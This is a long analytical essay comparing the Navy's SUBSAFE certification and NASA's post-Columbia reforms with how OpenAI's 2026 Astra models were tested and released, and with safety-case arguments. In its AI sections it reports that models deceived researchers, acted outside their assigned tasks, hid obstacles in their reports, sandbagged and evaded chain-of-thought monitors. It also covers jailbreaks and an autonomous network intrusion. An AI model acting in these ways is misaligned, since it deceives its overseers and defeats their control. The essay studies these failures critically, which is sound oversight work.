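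Much of its advice was also old. In 1990 government auditors had urged NASA to fund safety centrally, but it had not done so. A 1999 review found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" needed for a launch. The Navy's example mainly showed that a large organisation could follow such advice for decades.

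### An independent technical authority

The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Its main organisational proposal was an independent technical authority, with power to:

- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- control the analysis and reporting of hazards
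- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would have concentrated more power in one body than the Navy does, since a separate Navy office audits compliance with SUBSAFE. But the Board asked NASA only for a detailed plan before the next flight, and the reorganisation itself could come later.

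NASA's first plan, in September 2003, included little about the technical authority. NASA had already opened a safety centre in Virginia and said it was consistent with the Board's thinking, but withdrew that claim when the Board publicly disagreed. In October the chairman of the House Science Committee said NASA's early ideas fell "significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceNews. An internal review in early 2004 found that NASA's safety and engineering organisations still lacked authority and independence.

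O'Keefe was also reluctant to let outsiders approve the return to flight. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a National Academy of Sciences team could reject technical changes, and it turned down NASA's first two designs for repairing the booster joint. The Academy offered similar help in 2003, but NASA apparently declined. O'Keefe feared that outside approval would blur his managers' responsibility for safety. The Navy deals with this fair concern by holding the programme manager responsible while still requiring other people's agreement.

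NASA eventually copied the Navy's system of technical warrants quite closely. After about a year, a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced it with one based on NASA's existing engineering departments.

| Version | Who held the authority | Separation from the programmes |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's proposal, 2003 | One new body | Headquarters funding, with no role in cost or schedule |
| Warrant holders | Named experts appointed by the Chief Engineer | A separate pool of money, and no reporting to programme managers |
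| From 2006 | Engineering departments at NASA's centres, and a chief engineer for each project | A separate chain of command up to the Administrator |

Griffin's version looked much like the Navy's three-party division. Engineers certified that the requirements were good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. It also gave authority to people who knew the hardware well. The drawback was that the departments enforcing the requirements also did engineering work for the projects.

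NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later arrangement with three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, and presents it as carrying out the Board's recommendation. This overstates the match, because the Board had asked for a single body with sole power over waivers.

### Flying again

Discovery returned to flight in July 2005, sixteen months after NASA's original target. An independent task group had found that NASA met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before launch, according to BTW Media. NASA flew anyway, and the tank shed another large piece of foam. NASA then stopped flights for further redesign.

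The next mission, STS-121, was a harder test of the new arrangement. Programme managers wanted to launch, but engineering and safety officials objected because foam might still come off another part of the tank. The dispute went to Griffin, who approved the launch partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), Griffin wrote that the process had "worked well in that case".

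He was right that the dispute reached the top, unlike the engineers' worries about Columbia. But the objectors could not stop the process, as any party at a SUBSAFE certification meeting can if an issue is unresolved. Griffin accepted the risk over their objections.

Later reviews of the organisation were more encouraging. Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, to report every year on compliance with the Board's recommendations. The panel had been worried about technical authority since 2004, but its chairman, Joseph Dyer, was later pleased with NASA's progress, according to Aviation Week's *ASAP chair sees NASA ITA progress*. Progress in setting up technical authority is only weak evidence that it can stop a launch.

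The flight record cannot settle the question either. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, all safely. But even if the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 per cent.

### Why NASA needed so many exceptions

The Navy could refine its requirements over successive classes of similar submarines, but NASA had only a small fleet of experimental shuttles, which it treated as routine transport. By 2003 the shuttles had spent a total of about three years in orbit, while the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience. NASA's engineers therefore had much less evidence about which requirements were necessary, or even achievable.

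NASA's team noted that the agency's programmes had often needed to waive requirements they could not meet. Moving the authority to grant waivers from programme managers to independent engineers would not have solved that problem, because an engineer faced with an impossible requirement must still grant an exception, change the requirement or ground the vehicle.

The shuttle also offered fewer chances to gather evidence safely. A submarine crew can dive in small steps and turn back if something leaks, but a shuttle crew had to complete a full launch and re-entry on every mission. Stronger parts and backup systems also added weight, which was expensive to launch.

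In September 2003 NASA planned to finish its waiver review by the following January, which meant getting through roughly 30 to 40 waivers every working day. The shuttle programme was to do the review itself, and the Board doubted that the programme could critically examine exceptions it had created.

### Could private industry use it?

NASA is a government agency, but Leveson argues that private industry could adopt most of SUBSAFE, because contractors already do most of the work and certify it before the Navy does. A company also doesn't need military discipline to encourage people to report problems. A safety director at the chemical company DuPont told Congress in 2003 that the company rewarded employees who reported them, although that was DuPont's own account.

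The strongest objection is that the contractors follow rules set by their customer, the Navy, which decides whether a submarine is fit to sail and can refuse it. A company that used SUBSAFE for its own products would have to turn down its own sales, and an AI developer certifying its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

The shuttle programme is also a warning that contractors can do most of the work safely only if the customer still knows enough to challenge them. From 1996, NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Board concluded that NASA lost engineers and came to depend on the contractor to find problems.

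Leveson's argument is therefore convincing for training, record-keeping, control of materials and audits, but weaker for the final decision unless a regulator or powerful customer takes the Navy's place. The Aerospace Corporation is a possible model for an independent checker, but it had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003, so this kind of checking is expensive.

### What moved and what did not

NASA easily borrowed the Navy's training. When the Exchange began, the Navy was already teaching its staff about the Challenger disaster, while NASA had no regular course on it. In May 2003 Naval Reactors gave its Challenger seminar to 45 senior NASA managers. NASA took several years and more than one attempt to adopt separate reporting lines and named technical authorities.

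NASA did not adopt the rule that a vehicle stays on the ground until the evidence is complete, partly because refusing to launch would have disrupted its work much more than holding back a submarine usually disrupts the Navy's. The Navy can keep one submarine at the pier while the others sail. After Columbia, NASA had three shuttles left, all using the same type of tank, so a serious objection to the tank's foam applied to the whole fleet. Grounding the fleet would also have stopped construction of the space station.

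The Navy's rule also depends on its submarines being able to meet the requirements. The Board thought foam might have come off on every shuttle flight up to Columbia. If so, no shuttle had ever met the requirement, and to enforce it strictly, NASA would have had to ground the fleet until it could build a tank that did not shed foam.

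## The evidence behind two OpenAI release decisions

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI applied its release rules to two frontier models that followed GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of how the model had behaved in tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Far more evidence is public for one decision than for the other, and little of it would have satisfied the Navy.

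### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

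Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The explanation is plausible, because a model that keeps trying when a task is blocked is more likely to bypass a restriction it should have followed.

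But nobody outside the company can check it. A shelved model does not normally get a system card, so the public account consists of Jain's statement and press reports. The reports differ on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont described a delay, Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model, and Gangwar wrote that it had cancelled the launch.

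Under SUBSAFE, nobody has to prove that a submarine is unsafe to keep it at the pier, and a developer should not have to publish evidence to justify caution. But the details of a failed test help anyone judging the next release, because they show what standard a model must meet. The 13.8 per cent rejection rate for Thresher's joints is still instructive because the figure, the method and the standard are all on record. The timing of OpenAI's announcement also invites some suspicion, because it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking careful was useful. There is no particular reason to doubt the company's account, but published scores would have settled the question.

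### GPT-6.2 Astra, released

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient one. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major system cards, quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

OpenAI's safety framework grades dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. Both new models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached High for AI self-improvement. The findings on behaviour were mixed:

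- On most alignment tests, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
- They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.
- In some tests, Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.
- Both models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they turn down.

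OpenAI deserves credit for putting these results at the front of the document, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed seven weeks earlier. The summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra and gives no pass mark. If the standard was to be roughly as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 met it on most tests but fell short on honest reporting, which seems uncomfortably close to one of the faults that reportedly blocked GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI may have good grounds for treating the two cases differently, such as a large gap in how often or how seriously the models deceived people, but an outsider can't tell whether it does.

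Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores are bad news, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned and expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The finding about obstacles also shows how easily a result can lose its meaning when it is reported to the public. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline gives no comparison. A doubled rate might be tolerable if the original rate was very small, but not if it was large.

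### What an outside tester found

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

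Companies that sell custom DNA screen their customers' orders, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade that screening. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of the test's requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the same advice could work for the dangerous one.

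After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would probably never have encountered the weakness. The weakness still mattered because a jailbreak can get past a classifier and OpenAI can switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

This is the most encouraging episode in the record because an outside tester found a specific fault, OpenAI changed the model, and the tester measured it again before release. A shipyard would have to do more. At Portsmouth, a final report on a serious problem had to give its underlying cause, and a fall in the refusal rate from 100 per cent to 2 between versions must have had one. The second test also reused the benchmark that had exposed the fault, so it can't rule out a repair that works mainly on those questions. OpenAI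 had guarded against this problem in its own jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, where half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data.

### The Institute's network attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the launch. Its testers had both models attack the Institute's hardest simulated company network, which they had hardened without planting a way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never compromised it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

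The conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The result therefore shows a good deal about what the safeguards have to prevent, but little about what a member of the public could do with the released product.

In a shipyard, a test run on the wrong settings would be a non-conformance, and someone would have to repeat it or sign a reason for accepting it. The Institute disclosed the error and concluded that the result still supports OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems reasonable for a warning, since the error can only have made the models look more dangerous, and overrating a danger usually leads to some unnecessary protection. The same tolerance would be wrong in a test meant to show that a model is safe. A careful reader would also want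 to know how many runs the models did not complete, and why.

The Institute's test is good supporting evidence for the Critical rating, but it covers less than the rating describes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The test used only one such system, and it had no defenders. OpenAI had already given both models the rating on other grounds.

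### Passing an alignment test

When a model carries out an attack successfully, that proves it can. Alignment tests usually have to support the conclusion that a model will not do something, which is harder.

After a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. Twenty-five days after publishing this result, OpenAI shelved the next version, reportedly in part because it acted outside its assigned tasks. Whatever made GPT-6 Astra pass the test had not reliably carried over to its successor.

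OpenAI has been fairly open about the limits of such results. Six days after launch, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Models may also behave differently when tested, so behaving well in a test is only limited evidence that they will behave well in use.

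Unlike a submarine, a model can hide its faults from inspectors, which makes another result in the same card hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that fall might reflect poorer detection, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

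OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that the model broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is a fair point, and Mowshowitz, who is generally critical, accepts that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now. But unlike a steel bar in an impact test, a model can influence its own test, so alignment testers have to show that their monitoring still works on each new model, much as a shipyard calibrates its pressure gauges. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at defeating that monitoring.

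### Sorting the evidence by the Navy's rule

A result counts towards a SUBSAFE certificate only if it is verifiable and bears on a requirement written beforehand. OpenAI published a requirement in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two competent engineers could still read the same results and disagree about what is sufficient. The bond standard for Thresher's pipe joints was crude, but anyone with an ultrasonic reading could apply it.

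The requirement was also changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Navy often changed its own criterion too, so revision alone is not a fault. But readers need to know which version applied to which model, and whether anyone changed it while a model was waiting for approval.

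The table applies both tests to the main evidence. The last row comes from a different kind of requirement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2's launch, describes the company's protections for models in research, internal use and public release. For research workloads, OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

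| Evidence | Who measured it | Result | Could an outsider repeat it? | Does it show that a stated requirement is met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 alignment tests | OpenAI | Fell short | No; the public has only a statement and press reports | No; the bar is not public |
| GPT-6.2 alignment tests | OpenAI | Mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra | Only with OpenAI's tests and the same version of the model | No; the summary compares it with an earlier model |
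| DNA-screening refusals | SecureBio | 2.1%, then 100% after a change | Yes, with access to the special versions | Partly; the target is clear, but OpenAI had not published it as a condition of release |
| Network attack | UK AI Security Institute | Success in every completed run | Yes, with the Institute's network and a model without safeguards | It supports the Critical rating, which calls for safeguards but does not show that they work |
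| Stopping research workloads | OpenAI | A limit of 35 seconds | Yes, with access to the site and a clock | It could, once somebody records the timings |

The entries in the fourth column would be better if more people had access to the evidence. OQE has never had to be public, and the Navy does not publish its weld records, but an independent reviewer with permission must be able to examine it. SecureBio's work comes close to meeting that requirement. Its team chose its own methods, taking only suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the most out of the model, and reviewed its assessment against AEF-1, a published standard for transparent independent testing.

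The requirements column shows the larger problem, because access alone won't fix it. An auditor with full access to OpenAI could rerun every alignment test and confirm every score, and still be unable to say whether the model had passed.

Some tests are also hard to make both valid and repeatable. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The secrecy is sensible because a model may have read published results during training and could recall them. But nobody else can repeat the test without the answers, and making them public would spoil it. The usual solution is to have an independent party hold the questions. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, so it was not offering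 the score as proof of safety.

Even repeatable tests run honestly need careful records of how people ran them. On 22 September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on some health questions because it had configured the original test wrongly. The same day, it said it had updated some alignment tests and was adding GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. It also warns that readers generally should not compare scores from different system cards directly, because the questions and grading change. OpenAI's public log of these corrections is a good practice, similar in spirit to the Navy's record of every disturbed joint. Because the tests change, the reliability of a claim that a model is "similar to GPT-6 Astra" depends on running both models on the same version of the same test.

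### How long a result lasts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. People who thought the biological danger from AI was exaggerated could cite this result.

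This trial is better evidence than most of what appears in a system card, because it measured what people could do in the lab rather than what a model could answer on a written test. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, so finding "no significant difference" does not show that there was none.

The trial's larger limitation is that it tested models that were more than a year old when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Models' scores on SecureBio's virology test rose from late 2023 to late 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61 per cent of the questions correctly, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of the other biology tests. Even so, nobody could responsibly use the 2025 trial to show that a novice gains nothing from a model of late 2026.

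The trial still gives a reason to doubt that a high score on written questions translates into practical laboratory skill. That doubt may apply to later models too, because pipetting and keeping cells alive take practice, but somebody would have to repeat the trial to find out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November, so the company would have replaced the model before a trial lasting several months had finished.

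Under SUBSAFE's re-entry control, a yard retests only what its work has disturbed, which is enough because the rest of the submarine is unchanged. When a developer retrains a model, it is hard to tell which earlier results still hold. SecureBio found that the refusals almost disappeared between one model and the next, though presumably nobody had set out to remove them. A cautious rule would void every earlier result after retraining unless somebody could show that it still applied, and only fast, cheap tests could be repeated that often.

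### SaferAI's case against certifying models

The non-profit SaferAI has made the main argument that this kind of certification is not yet possible for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and submarines. Each industry combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot yet give strong guarantees because of how they make their products.

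Engineers choose a submarine's steel, joints and valves, and each part has a known job. Developers "grow" a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well on its training data. Nobody wrote down the internal logic that results, and researchers can explain only a little of it. Inspectors therefore have no drawing to check the finished model against, and three of SUBSAFE's four areas of certification (design, material and fabrication) mostly don't apply, which leaves only testing.

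SaferAI considers testing a weak substitute because watching a model in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere, with other users or among other AI systems. Engineers can calculate the water pressure on a hull from its depth, but no set of test questions can cover the uses of a general-purpose model, which people can ask for almost anything, in any language, over days of work and with access to other software.

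Some hazards also can't be tested directly. Testers can't let a model help with a real biological attack to find out how much it contributes, so they use harmless stand-ins and then have to argue that these are close enough to the real thing. According to the passage Turner quotes, a simulated laboratory exercise for GPT-6.2 used three benign organisms. The Navy has a similar problem with collisions and enemy attack, so it breaks small bars of cold steel, but it can draw on decades of metallurgy to predict from those results how a hull will behave.

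On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for structured safety arguments. In it, OpenAI acknowledges how difficult it is to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Touzet and colleagues propose two remedies. One, for the near term, would have developers map the routes from a model's capabilities to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. A capability score, such as the result of the Institute's network attack, would be one input to these estimates. Independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. Those limits would supply the pass mark that is missing today. But the estimates would be calculated probabilities of rare events with few precedents, the kind of figure that SUBSAFE rejects.

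In the longer term they want provably safe AI, built so that someone can prove mathematically that certain failures cannot occur. A proof would be excellent OQE because anyone with a proof-checking program can verify it in full.

The harder part is deciding what to prove. A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has one for "this model will not help anyone make a biological weapon", since the same paragraph about viruses can help both a student and an attacker. A proof also covers only the system as described, so a wrong assumption about the hardware or the users can make a correct proof irrelevant. Provable safety looks more achievable for small, well-defined parts, such as the software that decides which computers a model may connect to, than for the whole model.

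### Requirements that are ordinary engineering

The best reply to SaferAI is that a release depends on much more than the model's character, and much of the rest is ordinary engineering. SaferAI's call for "provable components" allows for this. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its models in an environment with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An inspector can check both safeguards by looking for a connection, then creating one on purpose to see whether the work stops.

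The 35-second limit is similar. Someone orders a stop at an unannounced moment, the system records when the last output appeared, and a second person repeats the exercise the next day. As long as the model cannot interfere with the mechanism, the shutdown does not depend on the model's internal logic, so it does not matter that nobody understands that logic. OpenAI seems to be building more equipment of this kind. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that the company announced on 9 November.

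Several other commitments in OpenAI's documents could become checkable requirements with little effort:

- OpenAI states that misalignment monitoring covers all use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools. An auditor could compare the log of such sessions with the monitor's own log and look for gaps.
- It encrypts the saved copies of its most capable models and restricts who can open them. Banks and their auditors have checked controls like these for decades.
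- It requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it in-house. Whatever the tests are worth, the dates show whether the passes came before the use.
- SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, would show whether the version on sale is the one that passed.

The last of these is the closest equivalent to the markings on submarine steel, because without it even perfect test results may have come from a different product than the one released.

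SaferAI's point about growing models is also weaker than it first appears, because nobody designs a steel casting crystal by crystal either. The foundry controls the recipe and the heat treatment, then breaks a sample to test the result. The difference is that one bar represents its batch fairly well, because metal from the same melt, treated the same way, behaves much the same throughout. A model's answer to one question can be a poor guide to its answer to the next, and a clever attacker will look for the exceptions.

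A developer can choose to restrict a model to a few customers or a few kinds of task, much as the Navy restricts a submarine to shallower water when its safety is in doubt. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but it planned a very short trial, with access for all its paying subscribers within days.

Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which a company under pressure will be tempted to trim. The checks also don't address the hardest question, which is whether the model's intentions are good and whether it is honest. A model could train offline, stop within 35 seconds, run under constant monitoring and match its fingerprint exactly, and still deceive its users, as GPT-6.1 reportedly did in testing. A certificate based on such checks would be as narrow as a SUBSAFE certificate, and would have to state plainly that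 it covered containment and record-keeping but not the model's intentions or honesty, which require other kinds of evidence.

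## Safety cases, the main alternative to fixed requirements

Fixed requirements suit the parts of a release where someone can define a pass in advance, such as stopping a workload within 35 seconds. Many AI safety researchers favour a safety case for the broader question of whether a model is safe enough to release. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and backs each step with evidence.

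Under SUBSAFE, the Navy sets the requirements and the shipyard proves that it has met each one. The yard does not have to show that a submarine meeting those requirements would survive a flood, because the Navy has already made that judgement. A developer writing a safety case has to justify the claim that its system is safe, but it can choose how to make the system safe and what argument to give.

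*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, and railways and self-driving car makers now use them too.

### Objective, argument, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The examples in the table come from the paper's sketch of a case for a chatbot that anyone can use.

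| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model lacks each of several dangerous capabilities |
| Evidence | Facts that support the claims | Test results with the code that produced them, and reports from people who tried to misuse the model |
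| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Free public access, with staff reviewing suspected misuse; a new case after substantial further training |

As with SUBSAFE, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. The scope of a safety case also partly serves as re-entry control, because it states which changes would require a new case.

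Safety cases have looser rules of evidence than SUBSAFE, though. Buhl and colleagues accept expert judgement alongside tests and mathematical proofs, so a safety case can rely partly on the kind of assurance the Navy refuses to accept from an experienced foreman.

### Arguing that a model is too weak

The most detailed public example for AI is a template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They wrote it with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to add seriously to the risk of cyberattacks. The argument runs from a broad claim down to test results:

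1. **Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.** The developer splits this claim into familiar kinds of attack and entirely new ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for those the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline.
2. **The model would not make familiar attacks much easier, even without safeguards.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, a technically minded non-expert looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure and exploits them. The model must not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
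3. **Certain exercises are a fair substitute for the real attack.** Testers can't attack a real power station, so they use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, show what score an apprentice would get.
4. **The model scored below that level.** Testers may let it work alone, work under supervision or assist a human volunteer.
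5. **The score reflects the model's real ability.** It could be too low because the testers made too little effort, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer documents the prompts, tools and extra training it used to get the best performance, and an independent reviewer reads the records.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose puzzles the model is bad at, and a company might hesitate to withdraw a profitable product.

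If a system card reports only that a model solved 30 per cent of a set of puzzles, it covers step 4 of the template, and readers have to guess at steps 2, 3 and 5.

One inference in the template looks doubtful. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But a tool that is useless to a beginner can still be valuable to an expert, who knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer.

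### When the model is strong enough

The second step fails for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Institute's hardest test network without human help. The conditions favoured the attacker, but the template's threshold is far lower than breaking into that network. A non-expert using this model without safeguards would hardly need an apprentice's skills.

The fifth step has weakened too. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models could deliberately underperform. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could sometimes do this without being detected when testers told it to evade the monitors.

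Buhl and colleagues expected arguments from weakness to run out as models improved. They describe three alternatives:

- Control: safeguards prevent the model from causing serious harm.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause serious harm but reliably will not.
- Deference: other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause serious harm.

For cyberattacks by users, the replacement has to be mainly a control argument. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives an idea of the ingredients. If a model reaches what Google calls a critical capability level, the company develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, user verification and fixes for jailbreaks. It then tests them and writes a safety case. A convincing case for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would need to establish at least the following:

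- Attackers cannot get past the refusals and filters often enough to carry out a serious attack.
- Monitoring catches those who do get past, and staff cut them off in time.
- Nobody can steal the model's files and run it without the safeguards.
- All this will remain true as attackers learn and the developer updates the model.

Each of these is harder to support than a low test score. A weak model usually remains weak when someone rewords a request, but a filter that blocks every known jailbreak may fail against a new one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also points out that a failed attack by the developer's own testers is useful evidence only if there is good reason to believe the testers were capable and motivated.

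Google also lets its assessors consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case one more release may add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

### Why let the developer argue?

The main reason for using safety cases is that nobody can yet write a complete set of requirements for a frontier model. Buhl and colleagues note that rules can also become outdated, and that developers have little reason to go beyond them. OpenAI created its test for models that exceed their authorised targets only after the Hugging Face security breach. A list of requirements written a year earlier would probably have lacked that test, so a model could have met every requirement and still been prone to exceeding its authorised targets.

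Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, argues that SUBSAFE is a poor guide for other industries for a similar reason. He helped develop Britain's offshore safety regime, so he is defending his own work. He says the Navy can prescribe methods because a single organisation runs a small number of similar submarine classes. Oil companies run many kinds of platform, and even those that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Frontier models are more like oil platforms in this respect, because each new model may behave in ways its predecessors did not.

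Compliance can also discourage people from thinking about what the rules have missed. Hopkins's *Explaining “Safety Case”* notes that the presidential commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout discussed the defects of America's prescriptive offshore rules at length. The commission recommended an approach based on the risks of each facility. According to a 2003 review that Wilkinson quotes, some British operators had never examined their operations so systematically before they prepared a safety case.

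SUBSAFE has this weakness too. The metallurgist in Tacoma thought testing steel at −73°C was stupid. A written argument linking that temperature to how a hull behaves in a collision would have given her something specific to dispute, though it might not have stopped her from falsifying the results.

### Leveson's objections

Leveson, whose work on SUBSAFE is largely admiring, is also the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2014) raised four objections in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article. The most important is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, and reviewers are prone to the same bias.

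The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described the loss as a pure technical failure. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers.

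Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible concern. Wilkinson, another supporter, says this risk is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously.

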